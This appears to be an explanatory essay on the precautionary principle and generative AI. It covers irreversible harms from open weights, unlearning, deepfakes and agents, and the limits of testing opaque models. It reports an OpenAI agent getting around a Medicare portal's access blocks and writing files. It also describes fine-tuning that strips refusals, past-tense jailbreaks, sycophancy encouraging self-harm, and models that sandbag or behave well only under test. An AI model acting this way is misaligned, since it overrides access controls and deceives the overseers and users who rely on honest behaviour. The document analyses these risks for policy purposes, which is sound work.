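# The Precautionary Principle and Generative AI: Irreversible Harms and Opaque Models

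## The precautionary principle and its four parts

The precautionary principle is a rule for deciding what to do about activities that might cause serious harm when that harm has not been proven. Under its milder versions, scientific uncertainty about a serious threat does not justify delaying protective measures, while stronger versions require those measures. The principle developed in environmental law to deal with pollutants and chemicals whose effects took decades to establish. Writers on technology policy have applied it to artificial intelligence since at least 2018.

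A developer of generative AI can face the kind of choice the principle is for. A generative AI model is a computer system that has learned from large amounts of data to produce text, images, code or actions, such as operating other software. What it has learned is stored in its weights, a very long list of numbers adjusted during training. Whoever has a copy of the weights can run the model and alter it. Suppose a developer has finished such a model and tested whether it could help someone make a dangerous pathogen. The results are unclear because the model answers some expert questions well and others badly, and the testers disagree about whether its help would make any difference to a real attacker.

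The developer has three options. It can publish the weights for anyone to download (an open-weight release), which lets researchers and small companies study and adapt the model freely, but nobody can recall the copies. It can offer hosted access, keeping the weights on its own servers and answering requests from there, so that it can refuse some requests, cut off a user or withdraw the whole model. Or it can delay release and keep testing, in which case people go without any benefits the model would have brought. Nobody has shown whether the model is dangerous or safe. Which option the developer should choose under the precautionary principle depends on the version of the principle.

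### What a precautionary rule has to specify

The OECD report *Understanding and Applying the Precautionary Principle in the Energy Transition* reports at least 19 definitions of the principle in the academic literature. Early laws also had their own wordings. According to the OECD, a Swedish act of 1969 let authorities impose protective measures or a ban without demonstrating that damage would occur, as long as the risk was not too remote. West Germany's clean-air law of 1970 contained a *Vorsorgeprinzip*, the term from which the English name comes. The European Union later wrote the principle into its treaties without defining it.

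Per Sandin, a Swedish philosopher, found in 1999 that most versions of the precautionary principle that prescribe anything share four elements. *Five charges against the precautionary principle* (Sandin, Peterson and colleagues, 2002) condensed them into one conditional: if there is a threat, and the threat is uncertain, then some kind of action is mandatory. To fill in the four elements, a rule-maker has to state which kinds of hazard count, how much evidence short of full certainty is enough, what measures the rule covers, and how binding they are.

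According to *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle* (Turner and Hartzell, 2004), Neil Manson, another philosopher, proposed a similar structure in 2002 with only three parts: a damage condition, a knowledge condition and a remedy. Sandin's extra element, the force of the rule, is worth keeping because it distinguishes a regulator who *may* restrict a model from one who *must*. The threat, evidence and restriction can be the same in both cases, but the developer will still want to know which rule applies.

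None of the four parts is easy to specify, including how much evidence of harm the rule should require. Turner and Hartzell describe a dilemma in which, if the faintest indication of harm is enough, every risky activity triggers the rule, but if much more is required, the rule no longer applies to the uncertain cases it was meant for. Sandin and colleagues think a phrase such as "strong scientific evidence" would be adequate, since courts routinely interpret such phrases, and they cite a 1985 Swedish chemicals law that required a "reasonable scientific foundation". But they concede that most formulations set no level at all. This is most of the problem for the developer with the ambiguous pathogen tests, because its testers have more than a hunch but much less than a finding.

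The precautionary measure is also ambiguous. Turner and Hartzell distinguish four kinds of precaution: abstaining from the activity, making the harm less likely, reducing the damage while the activity continues, and arranging in advance to repair the damage afterwards. For the developer, delaying release is abstention. Hosting the model and filtering dangerous questions makes the harm less likely, and being able to cut off a misuser limits the damage. A compensation fund would be an arrangement for repair, though it is hard to see what it would repair after an epidemic. A requirement to take precautions therefore does not by itself require the developer to withhold the model.

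### Rio and Wingspread

Two texts have become the standard examples, and they define the principle's four parts very differently. One is Principle 15 of the *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992. Where there are threats of "serious or irreversible damage", states must not use a "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental degradation. They are to apply this approach "according to their capabilities".

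The other came out of a three-day meeting in January 1998 at Wingspread, the Johnson Foundation's headquarters in the United States. The Science and Environmental Health Network (SEHN), an American organisation that links science with the public interest, convened the meeting. Its 32 participants included scientists, lawyers, treaty negotiators and activists, according to SEHN's *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998). The text they agreed, SEHN's *Wingspread Statement on the Precautionary Principle*, calls for precautionary measures when an activity raises threats of harm to human health or the environment, even if some causal links are "not fully established scientifically". It also places the burden of proof on "the proponent of an activity, rather than the public", which means the proponent must supply the evidence and loses the argument if it is missing.

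| | Rio Declaration, Principle 15 | Wingspread Statement |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Serious or irreversible damage to the environment | Any threat of harm to human health or the environment |
| State of knowledge | Anything short of full scientific certainty | Some causal links not fully established |
| Measure | Cost-effective measures against environmental degradation | Precautionary measures of no stated kind, after a look at all the alternatives |
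| Force | None of its own; it rules out one reason for postponement | Measures "should" follow |
| Burden of proof | No mention | On whoever proposes the activity |

The row on force makes the largest difference. Principle 15 obliges nobody to take a precaution. Turner and Hartzell observe that someone who takes no precautions complies fully with it, so long as they do not justify themselves by pointing to scientific uncertainty. Our developer could publish the weights and explain that hosting is expensive, or that a rival is about to publish anyway. The only reason it could not give is that nobody has proved the model dangerous. Even this restriction applies only by analogy, because the Rio Declaration is about states and the environment, and the developer is a company whose model may pose a pathogen risk.

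The Wingspread Statement applies directly to developers because it calls on corporations, among others, to take a precautionary approach to "all human endeavors". A threat to human health is enough, even if the damage would be neither serious nor irreversible. Some measure should therefore follow, but the statement does not specify which. Hosted access might satisfy it as well as delay would, and the participants wanted the alternatives examined through an open and democratic process that includes the people the activity might affect. Turner and Hartzell fairly object that the passive voice of the central sentence ("precautionary measures should be taken") leaves open who must act and who must pay.

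They also point out that the shift in the burden of proof is a separate demand that does not follow from that central sentence. In the developer's situation, this demand matters most, because when test results are inconclusive, whoever carries the burden loses. If the public has to prove danger, the developer can release the weights. If the developer has to prove safety, it must keep the weights on its servers or delay the model. A separate question is how much proof would be enough. SEHN's own explanation says that those responsible for an activity must vouch for its harmlessness and answer for any damage, but hardly any useful technology is harmless. Such demands are open to the objection that precaution, taken strictly, forbids everything.

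Writers commonly call the Rio version weak and the Wingspread version strong. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, for instance, contrasts them by strength. Sandin and colleagues consider those labels poorly chosen because the two versions differ in kind. In their terms, Rio is *argumentative*, a restriction on what people may offer as a reason, and Wingspread is *prescriptive*, a rule about what to do. They have little interest in the argumentative kind because, they write, it amounts to a ban on arguing from ignorance, which is a fallacy anyway.

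That is logically correct, but it understates Rio's political value. In the European Environment Agency's *More or less precaution?*, David Gee reviews dozens of case studies of hazards such as asbestos, leaded petrol and tobacco, and finds that companies regularly defended their products by "manufacturing doubt" out of gaps in the science. Decades commonly passed between the early warnings and any action. If appeals to uncertainty are what delay action in practice, ruling them out has some value, even though the people who relied on them can look for another argument.

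### Risk, uncertainty and ignorance

"Lack of full scientific certainty" covers several conditions, and decision theorists distinguish three. Under *risk*, one knows the possible outcomes and can assign a probability to each. Under *uncertainty*, one knows the possible outcomes but has no probabilities for them, or none precise enough to be meaningful. Under *ignorance*, one does not know all the possible outcomes. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives these definitions and warns that usage varies.

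Wynne (2019), in *False Dogmas of Science in Understanding the PP*, writes risk as R = p·C, the probability of an effect times its consequences. Suppose one in 100,000 health conversations with an AI service contains a dangerously wrong drug dose, and the service handles ten million health conversations a day. It would then give about a hundred dangerous answers daily. One can compare that figure with the error rate of pharmacists or the cost of a filter, and debate it in the ordinary way.

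The formula does not fit the pathogen question. The feared outcome is known, but its probability depends on how many people would try, how far they would get without the model and how much the model would add, and the developer's tests establish none of these. This is uncertainty. Ignorance, which is worse, would cover a use of the model that nobody has thought of and that developers therefore do not test for. Wynne describes it as a condition in which people do not even know the correct questions to ask. He argues that scientific advice to governments has neglected these distinctions for almost thirty years, and that taking them seriously requires a more ambitious principle than one about calculable risk.

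Precaution also differs from prevention in how much is known about the harm. Sandin and colleagues note that measures against a harm are prevention when the evidence for it is conclusive, and can count as precaution only when the evidence is incomplete. *The Idea of Precaution* likewise assigns calculable risks to prevention and reserves precaution for cases where people know little about the probability. It examines the thesis that, in such cases, people have a duty to limit possible damage even if all they know is that the probability is above zero. This version of the knowledge part makes the rule very demanding, because so little knowledge is enough to trigger the duty.

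Smoking shows how a hazard can move from calling for precaution to calling for prevention. Gee, writing for the European Environment Agency, dates the scientific work and public argument over smoking and lung cancer from the 1940s to the 1980s. In the 1950s and 1960s the hazard was likely but unproven, and governments could have taken precautionary action. They mostly did not, and by the 1990s they could only prevent known harm. The line between the two is not sharp because some scientific doubt always remains, as the European Commission acknowledges in a passage quoted by the OECD, but the distinction still matters for AI. A filter that blocks wrong drug doses is ordinary prevention. Keeping the weights private because of the pathogen tests would be precaution, and the developer would have to defend it without being able to say how much harm it had avoided.

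### How the principle reached AI

Kuziemski made an early call to apply the principle to AI in an opinion article for Project Syndicate in May 2018. He was writing about "advanced predictive algorithms", some years before generative models were widely used. He started from how little anyone knew, citing a comparison of 19 major studies of automation whose forecasts of jobs destroyed worldwide ranged from 1.8 million to two billion. Given this uncertainty, he argued, policymakers could not wait for the science to catch up, and they should not treat a lack of evidence of harm as evidence that there is no harm.

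Kuziemski traced the principle to the Rio Declaration, but much of what he wanted from it is closer to the Wingspread Statement. He wanted to shift the burden of responsibility to the creators of algorithms and make companies and governments consider several options, neither of which is in Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration. He also wanted developers to be able to explain their algorithms' decisions, which is in neither document. He wanted all of this in place before irreversible harm occurred.

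A 2023 open letter similarly asked for a six-month pause in developing the most powerful models so that people could assess their dangers. Kyler, who directs an environmental organisation in the American state of Georgia, considers that letter consistent with the precautionary principle and calls for the principle itself in *Humanity must adopt safeguards on AI before it gets out of control*, a newspaper opinion piece of August 2026. He takes his version from Wingspread but misquotes it, writing that the causal links are "not established scientifically" where the original has "not *fully* established". The omission greatly lowers the evidence required by the knowledge part of the rule, because a threat with no scientific support at all could then trigger the same duties as one with some, incomplete evidence.

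These are opinion pieces, and neither contains evidence that precaution would work well on AI. They are useful mainly because both raise the same two worries, eight years apart. One is irreversible harm, which people can undo only with extraordinary effort, money or time, if at all. The other is opacity, which means people cannot trace a system's outputs to reasons or causes they can understand and check. Kuziemski called it "blackboxing", and Kyler writes of the "black box" risks of generative AI.

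Irreversibility and opacity belong to different parts of the rule, because irreversibility is a feature of the threat and opacity is a feature of the state of knowledge. Rio explicitly mentions irreversibility. No official formulation mentions opacity, though Gee comes close when he lists a low ratio of knowledge to ignorance among the grounds for precaution. Whether opacity alone could justify precaution is a harder question. The developer faces both worries, and the choice of release option affects only one of them. Neither hosted access nor an open-weight release makes the model easier to understand, but with hosted access the developer can switch off a dangerous model without learning why it is dangerous, which is no longer possible after an open-weight release.

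## How harms from generative AI become irreversible

Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration applies to "serious or irreversible damage" but defines neither term. A developer who wants to follow it needs to know which of its model's harms would be irreversible and how much time there would be to undo the others. Some harms that people call irreversible can be repaired if someone is willing to pay.

### What "irreversible" can mean

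The word "irreversible" is useful for policy only if it covers much less than every loss. In one sense every loss is irreversible, because time runs only forwards. In *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2008) gives the example of someone who plays tennis instead of working and never gets the afternoon back.

In the most literal sense, a harm is irreversible if nobody can restore the earlier state, whatever they spend, as with death. More often, restoration is possible but extremely slow or expensive, as with a felled forest. Sunstein suspects that these cases lie on a continuum with no sharp line, so the practical question is how much it would cost to reverse a harm.

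"Irreversible" can also mean that money cannot replace the loss because the thing lost was different in kind. Sunstein's examples include an extinct species and a wild river that engineers rebuild as an artificial watercourse. He does not claim that such things are infinitely valuable, since people will pay only so much to save a species. But a payment does not put back what has gone. (He also discusses an economic meaning, to do with the value of keeping choices open, which concerns the timing of a decision.)

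In *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, Sunstein (2018) argues that people can sometimes do something to restore the earlier state, but either it is not enough or outsiders can never know whether it is. This doubt is common with digital harms because copies are easy to hide.

A harm can be irreversible in any of these senses without being serious. Losing a wisdom tooth is irreversible, as Sunstein notes, but nobody wants special precautions against it. Likewise, a developer cannot recall a model's weights after publishing them, but has no need to if the model only writes limericks.

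### Copied weights

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) compares two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, which ran on its own servers, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the earlier version. It also published the weights of another model, gpt-oss-120b, which people download more than three million times a month from Hugging Face, a website for sharing models. If that model had turned out to be dangerous, OpenAI and Hugging Face could have made it harder to get by taking down the file, but they could not have deleted the copies on other people's computers.

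Hosted access avoids this problem only while the weights stay secret. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) points out that a developer cannot shut down the systems that others build with its weights, whether the weights were leaked or published.

People also make new copies from existing ones. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (10a Labs, 2026) reports a search of Hugging Face for models altered to stop refusing harmful requests. The search found 3,471 such models from January 2024 to March 2026, along with 8,164 compressed versions that run on ordinary computers, or about 2.4 for each altered model. Most of the compressed versions came from different people than the altered models did, so deleting an altered model leaves its compressed versions in place. The report also identifies 1,643 applications built on such models and classifies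 a quarter of them as explicitly malicious. The rest could serve legitimate or harmful purposes. These numbers are rough because an AI classifier did the sorting and some uploads may be duplicates.

Hosts can act on this, but they have done little. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), an earlier study with a much higher count of 11,598 altered models, found that Hugging Face had flagged only 16.5% of them. The flagged models were still on the site, with a label saying they were unsuitable for some audiences.

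If nobody can recall the weights, the developer might try to build in safeguards that survive release. These have to be in the weights themselves, because whoever runs the model can switch off any filters that run alongside it. Such a safeguard is usually a trained tendency to refuse dangerous requests. Users can weaken that tendency by fine-tuning the model, or training it further on a small set of new examples. Researchers measure a safeguard's durability by the number of fine-tuning steps (small adjustments of the weights) it withstands.

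Safeguards meant to resist fine-tuning have performed poorly so far. Casper and colleagues report that developers often claim their new safeguards can withstand fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of examples. When other researchers attack the same safeguards, the best of them last only several hundred steps of fine-tuning.

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) more systematically tested 21 open-weight models, five of them with extra protection, against nine kinds of modification. To exclude attacks that merely wrecked a model, it counted only those that lowered the model's score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning by no more than a tenth. Every model's safeguards failed against at least one kind of modification. On a scale from 0 to 1 for how fully and convincingly a model answers harmful requests, all 21 scored above 0.74 after the most effective attack.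 This scale measures compliance, though, and a model that complies may still lack the knowledge to help anyone do damage.

Keeping hazardous knowledge out of a model may be a better safeguard than training the model to refuse to share it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed documents on certain biological topics from the training data. The strictest filter removed between 8% and 9% of all documents. The resulting models withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on the missing subject, more than ten times as many as the best safeguards added after training, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

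There are several reasons to be cautious about this result. The models were small, with 6.9 billion parameters, and the test questions covered harmless knowledge as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. When the researchers supplied the missing information along with a question, the models could use it. None of the defences they tried, alone or together, withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with supplied documents. Casper and colleagues add that one attempt at filtering for gpt-oss was ineffective, and that even thousands of steps of fine-tuning may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. It is unknown how much the difficulty of finding suitable training material would hinder an attacker.

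Once someone has downloaded a model's weights, the developer can't take them back. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) therefore treats the choice of release channel as especially important and describes staged release, in which a developer opens access gradually and watches what people do with the model. For example, the developer could start with hosted access, then admit a group of researchers, and publish the weights only if nothing alarming turned up.

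Once a generative AI model has been released and copied, nobody can undo the copying, but harm does not necessarily follow. An old model stored on a disk injures no one, and if it is good at finding software vulnerabilities, people can patch them. When these defenses fail, the victims of misuse bear the loss, and they usually had no say in the model's release.

Keeping weights private can also do lasting damage. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), closed weights might, for some models, hinder open science or concentrate a great deal of power. People who gain such power may not give it back. The decision whether to release weights illustrates Sunstein's general point that irreversible losses can follow whichever option is chosen.

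### Personal data absorbed in training

A developer cannot delete a customer's address from a trained model and check that it is gone, as a shop can with its database, because the address has no separate entry in the model's weights. Training on the address slightly changed a great many of these numbers, which the model also uses for everything else it can do.

"Machine unlearning" methods try to remove the influence of chosen data from a model without retraining it. The traditional standard, according to *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025), is that the treated model should behave exactly like one retrained without the data. The aim for language models is usually looser, in that the model should no longer have the unwanted content memorised but should keep the rest of what it learned. Requests can range from removing a single leaked letter to removing everything the model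 retains about a person, which is a much larger job.

Existing unlearning methods are better at hiding information than removing it. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) surveys recent tests and concludes that models consistently still leak the supposedly forgotten material after unlearning, for instance when someone rewords a question or asks it in another language. *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) cites experiments in which later fine-tuning, even on unrelated data, brought the content back. It also cites work in which unlearning badly damaged the model's other abilities. Developers therefore have to balance removing the data thoroughly against keeping the model useful.

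A modern chatbot may also search documents, keep notes about users and receive regular updates, so removing data from its weights may not be enough. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, conclude that testing the model alone is not enough to show that the data is gone from those documents and notes, or that an update won't bring it back. For example, a developer might remove an address completely from the weights, but the chatbot could still find it in an old note.

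Developers can still remove absorbed data by deleting it from the training set and retraining the model from the beginning. The absorption is irreversible in the sense that undoing it is expensive. Nobody is likely to retrain a large model for one person's letter, but developers replace their models fairly often, and leaving the letter out of the next one takes little work if they know where it came from. Until then, they can filter the outputs of a hosted model. If they have published the weights, neither remedy affects the copies already in circulation.

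The harm becomes irreversible when a model reveals personal information to someone who should not have it. If a stalker learns an address this way, retraining the model will not make the stalker forget it. The person harmed is the one whose information was revealed, who may never have used the service.

### Fabricated images and other published outputs

Image models can produce sexual pictures of real people who never posed for them. Published weights have made this harder to stop. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for producing AI-generated child sexual abuse material. The operator of a hosted service can refuse such requests, but it cannot delete a picture that someone has already saved.

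Websites can delete the copies they host, and if they act quickly, fewer people see and save the picture. But the person in it cannot find out how many private copies exist or whether one will reappear in five years. This is the situation Sunstein described in 2018, in which nobody can tell whether the repair was enough. A court may award damages, which may help but do not restore the person's privacy or standing. Proving that the picture is fake may also achieve little, since the people who shared it may have known that from the start. Of the losses considered here, only death is closer to Sunstein's idea of something money cannot replace.

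Some false outputs cause harm that can be mostly reversed. A fabricated recording might convince investors that a company's director has resigned. The harm depends on people believing the recording, so a prompt correction removes most of it, although investors who have already sold their shares may have lost money. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists correction and notification among the ways to recover from synthetic media, but warns that there is little evidence about how well these measures work for AI. A correction seems likely to help the company much more than it helps the person in the intimate picture.

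### Actions by AI agents in outside systems

An AI agent is a system that uses a generative model to act through other software, for example by visiting websites or running code. Many of its mistakes are easy to reverse, but only if someone notices them in time. People can cancel an order or restore a deleted file from a backup, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists offline backups among the recovery measures for cyberattacks.

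In June 2026, an OpenAI agent looking up medical spending figures during an internal company evaluation got into restricted parts of a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's universal health insurance scheme. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that the portal had refused the agent access and that the agent had found a way around the blocks (Jose and Thomas, 2026, *Albanese calls OpenAI agent's Medicare breach 'unacceptable'*). The agent read non-public files and, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI AI Agent Breaches Australia's Medicare Portal*, wrote files onto an internal server.

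The government's own systems did not detect any of this. OpenAI learned of it in August while reviewing its agents' activity, a review prompted partly by a July incident at Hugging Face. It informed Services Australia, the agency responsible for the portal, on 10 September. *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Albanese dated the access to 18 June, twelve weeks before OpenAI's notice. Services Australia took another five days to report the matter to the national cybersecurity centre.

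The damage appears to have been small, and none of it is known to be irreversible. The portal held aggregate statistics, not individual claims, bank details or medical histories, and OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent reached patient records. Investigators were still examining whether the agent had also reached three other Australian systems.

That depended largely on what happened to be on the portal. Suppose the agent had altered records at an organisation that keeps its backups for thirty days. The last clean copy would have been deleted by 18 July, before OpenAI knew about the breach and almost eight weeks before it told anyone in Australia. While that copy existed, a technician could have restored the records in an afternoon. Afterwards, people would have had to reconstruct them by hand, if they could do so at all. If the agent had instead published patients' histories,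 backups would not have helped.

A harm can therefore become irreparable before anyone detects it. OpenAI had full control of this model throughout and could have switched it off at any moment, but switching off an agent does not reverse what it has already done. Hosted access thus offers less protection than the earlier comparison with open weights might suggest. For agents, keeping good logs and promptly warning the affected organisation do more to keep a harm reversible than the ability to withdraw the model. The developer has to provide much of the logging and warning, although the organisation and the people in its records bear the loss.

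### Deaths and weapons knowledge

Death is irreversible, and money cannot replace the person who died. Sunstein observes, however, that irreversibility in such cases is part of how serious the harm is. A pollutant that kills 200 people is worse than one that makes 200 people ill, but calling the deaths "irreversible" does not add a separate reason to act. The same is true of deaths from the wrong drug doses in the earlier example, which remain a matter for ordinary prevention.

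Once a model has explained to someone how to make a weapon, that person can remember the explanation or keep notes and pass it on, even if the developer later withdraws the model. The developer can therefore prevent this spread only by acting before the user has the answer.

Even so, a model's answer is usually far from enough to cause an epidemic. An attacker also needs materials, equipment and practical skill, and other people can intervene. Companies that make DNA to order can screen requests for dangerous sequences and check who their customers are. If an attack happens anyway, health authorities can trace contacts, quarantine people who were exposed and hand out stockpiled vaccines or antibiotics. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists all of these measures, which may stop an attack or limit deaths. But it also cites a study suggesting that attackers currently have the advantage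 over defenders in biology and that AI may increase it.

The model's role in an attack also depends on whether it provided anything new. Withholding an explanation protects nobody if the same explanation is in a library book, but it matters a great deal if the model put together scattered facts that the attacker could never have combined. The ambiguous pathogen tests in our example don't show which is true of the developer's model. But if the model does make an attack possible, the loss could fall on people in any country, including those who gained nothing from its release.

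### Dependence, lost skills and displaced institutions

Irreversible harm can develop slowly, without an accident or attack. A tax office, for example, might let an AI system draft its decisions and at first have experienced officials check every draft. It might then stop hiring juniors because the system does the work they used to learn on. After the experienced officials retired over the next fifteen years, nobody there would be able to tell a bad decision from a good one. To go back, the office would have to train new officials with no one to teach them.

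The office could have reversed each of these steps at the time, but each made the next reversal harder. Psychology adds to the difficulty. Sunstein discusses an American environmental case in which Judge Stephen Breyer wrote of an instinct "not to tear down projects once they are built". Officials who have spent years reorganising their office around a system are unlikely to want to learn that it was a mistake.

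Kulveit and colleagues argued in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that whole societies could become unable to reverse their reliance on AI. Economies and states have served ordinary people partly because they needed them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI systems took over most of that work, those who run the institutions would have less reason to consider everyone else. Ordinary people would also lose the leverage that came from being needed, so they might be unable to reverse the change even if they wanted to.

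This argument describes a possible future in which AI replaces people in many areas at once and governments fail to respond. Without both conditions, the usual remedies still apply. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions reskilling programmes for displaced workers and arrangements that keep people involved so that critical functions continue when an AI system fails. The tax office could have kept a few officials deciding cases by hand. That would have used up some of the savings every year, so an office under pressure to save money might not do it. Later staff and taxpayers would bear the cost of that decision, which could become too large to pay without anyone having to notice.

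| Channel | What people can still undo | When the window closes | Who bears the loss | Sense of "irreversible" that fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copied weights | Hosts can take down files, but nobody can recall private copies | At the first download or leak | Victims of later misuse | Impossible to undo the copying; the harms that follow vary |
| Personal data absorbed in training | Developers can retrain without the data; unlearning is unreliable | When the weights are public or the wrong person has the information | The person described | Too costly; impossible after disclosure |
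| Fabricated images and other outputs | Websites can delete copies; corrections work against some false reports | When someone saves a private copy or acts on a false report | The person depicted, or those deceived | Money cannot replace the loss of privacy; false reports are often repairable |
| Actions by AI agents | Technicians can restore files and records if they learn of the problem | When the last clean backup expires or private data gets out | The affected organisation and the people in its records | Often repairable at a price; impossible for leaked secrets |
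| Deaths and weapons knowledge | Screening and medical measures can stop or limit an attack | When the user has the answer; for the victims, at death | People anywhere, most of whom had no say | Impossible, and money cannot replace the loss |
| Dependence, lost skills and displaced institutions | Organisations can retrain staff and restore old procedures | No fixed date; the cost rises over years | Later workers, taxpayers and citizens | Too costly; impossible if people lose the power to change course |

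## Why testing an opaque model leaves its risks unknown

Running more tests would not resolve the uncertainty for the developer with the ambiguous pathogen tests, though it would for most products. An engineer who doubts whether a steel beam will hold can load sample beams until they break, and because she knows how steel behaves, she can predict from a few dozen breakages what other beams will bear. The developer has no such knowledge of its model, so it cannot work out from a count of right and wrong answers how the model would respond to a question nobody has asked.

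### What makes a model opaque

Jenna Burrell distinguished three sources of opacity in a 2016 article. A company may keep a system's workings secret. The people who use the system or are affected by it may lack the expertise to understand it. Or the computation may be so large, and so unlike human reasoning, that even an expert with full access cannot follow it.

A government can reduce secrecy by requiring disclosure. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that developers usually limit what they reveal about training data. They can have legitimate reasons, such as protecting intellectual property, but the secrecy can also conceal doubtful practices such as training on unlicensed material. Outsiders can't easily build their own copy to study, because training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars. A lack of expertise is easier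 to fix, by hiring experts. But our developer already employs experts and has full access to its own information, and it still cannot explain its test results because it doesn't understand the model's computation.

In *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, Wood and Rebera (2026) distinguish opacity in practice from opacity in principle. A system is opaque in practice if someone with enough skill and time could understand it, but the people dealing with it lack that skill or time. For example, it may have too many weights to inspect, or the developer may replace it before reviewers finish. A system is opaque in principle if no human being, including its developer, is in a position to understand it. Wood and Rebera think virtually all systems trained on large datasets are opaque in both ways.

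The claim about opacity in principle is the weaker of the two. A developer can read every weight in its model and rerun every calculation, but it lacks a theory of what the numbers mean. Wood and Rebera count mathematics that is not "yet" known among the causes of opacity in principle, so a later discovery could remove opacity of that kind. The distinction hardly matters for a release decision this year, though. Researchers often cannot trace how a particular input leads to a particular output, according to Bengio and colleagues, and existing explanation methods depend on major simplifying assumptions.

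### Where ordinary risk assessment breaks down

Assessing a chemical's risks usually takes four steps, each of which is difficult to apply to a general-purpose model. For a paint solvent, assessors first identify the hazard, such as liver damage. Next they find out how much damage each dose does, and then they estimate how much solvent painters breathe in. Finally, they characterise the risk, perhaps as one extra case of liver disease per 100,000 painters.

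Hazards are hard to identify because the model accepts any text, so its possible harms are as varied as the things people do with text. AEI's *Harm, Safety, Effective AI Risk Management, and Regulation* (2024), a post from an American think tank, argues that nobody can manage a harm without first being able to define it. Developers of language models cannot define all of theirs, because users put the models to countless purposes and even the developers do not know why a model produces a specific output. The post concludes that developers can at best manage harms they have already encountered. This is slightly overstated, since developers also test for disasters that have never happened, including the pathogen case, though they can only do so once somebody has thought of the disaster.

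Even when testers know which hazard to look for, it is easier to confirm that a model has a dangerous ability than to rule it out. One working set of instructions shows that the model can produce them, but a failure may only mean that the testers asked badly. Bengio and colleagues cite researchers who got around safety training by putting harmful requests in the past tense. Some abilities also come to light only after release, when users connect the model to new tools, train it further or let it compute for longer before it answers. Responsible developers will also be reluctant to run some tests, because the most direct way to find out whether a model can help make a weapon is to start making one with its help.

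It is also hard to relate exposure to harm. Toxicologists can measure how the damage from a solvent increases with the dose. A language model has no comparable dose, since one answer to one person might do more harm than a million answers to everyone else. Small changes to the model can also have effects that standard tests miss. In one study that Bengio and colleagues describe, researchers adjusted language models to sound warmer, which made them 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice. Yet the models scored about as well as before on the usual benchmark tests.

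The third step requires the developer to know who will use the model, how often and for what. A developer that hosts the model can learn this from its logs, but only after release, and one that publishes the weights may never learn it. Exposure also depends on whether a person checks the output before it takes effect. Wood and Rebera imagine a security camera system that wrongly flags an unarmed man as a threat. A guard checks the footage, sees no weapon and takes no action. If the same system is part of a weapon that fires by itself, the error may kill the man.

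Wynne's formula R = p·C still holds, but the developer has no reliable number for the probability, so it can say little in its final statement of risk. Products in other safety-critical industries often have to meet a numerical standard of reliability. Bengio and colleagues say that computer scientists cannot yet give comparable assurances about AI. The developer can report that its testers found no serious danger, but Bengio and colleagues warn against reading this as a finding of low risk, because bugs frequently escape testers, especially those with limited access or resources.

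### What a clean test record proves

If the developer's model makes no dangerous error in 10,000 tests, statistics can put an upper limit on how often it might still fail.

If a model's true failure rate is *p*, its chance of passing all of *n* independent tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. When it passes them all, the 95% upper bound on *p* is the failure rate at which that result would have had a 5% chance of occurring, found by solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. When *p* is small, the solution is close to −ln(0.05)/*n*, which is almost exactly 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

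If a model passes 10,000 tests without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is 3 in 10,000, or 0.03%. If people then use the model a billion times, the test record is compatible with anywhere from zero to 300,000 failures, and the developer cannot tell from the tests where in that range the number will fall.

The health service described earlier gives a dangerously wrong drug dose in one of every 100,000 conversations. A developer who ran 10,000 tests on it would have about a 90% chance of seeing no failures. Ruling out a failure rate that high with 95% confidence would take about 300,000 tests without a failure, and ruling out a rate of one in a billion would take three billion. A computer can generate that many questions, but someone still has to judge reliably whether each dose is right, or whether a laboratory procedure would work.

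All of this assumes that the tests are independent and resemble real use. If the 10,000 tests are a hundred questions in a hundred wordings each, and the model tends to get all the wordings of a question right or all of them wrong, the developer has closer to a hundred tests. The bound rises from 0.03% to about 3%. Or suppose the tests left out some kinds of use, such as conversations in a language the testers don't speak, and these make up 1% of a billion real uses. The clean record gives no bound on the failure rate in those ten million uses.

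Real use differs from tests in ways that matter. Bengio and colleagues cite a medical study of more than 300,000 real interactions in which models with strong benchmark results still gave some unsafe or ambiguous answers.

The assumption does not hold at all for an attacker. Ordinary users run into a failure at some average rate, while an attacker searches for a wording that works and can then reuse it or share it. The developer therefore learns very little about the pathogen risk from the failure rate in ordinary conversations. It needs to know whether a determined person could find even one way to cause the failure.

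### Models that can tell a test from real use

Testing AI also poses a peculiar problem, because a model may be able to distinguish a test from ordinary use. This ability is called *evaluation awareness*, though the term does not imply that the model is conscious. A model that behaved well only when a prompt looked like a test could pass every test, and its results would not show how it behaves with the public. Tests could also make a model look worse behaved or less capable than it is. It might behave badly in a simulation because nothing there has consequences, or deliberately underperform on a test of its abilities, which researchers call sandbagging.

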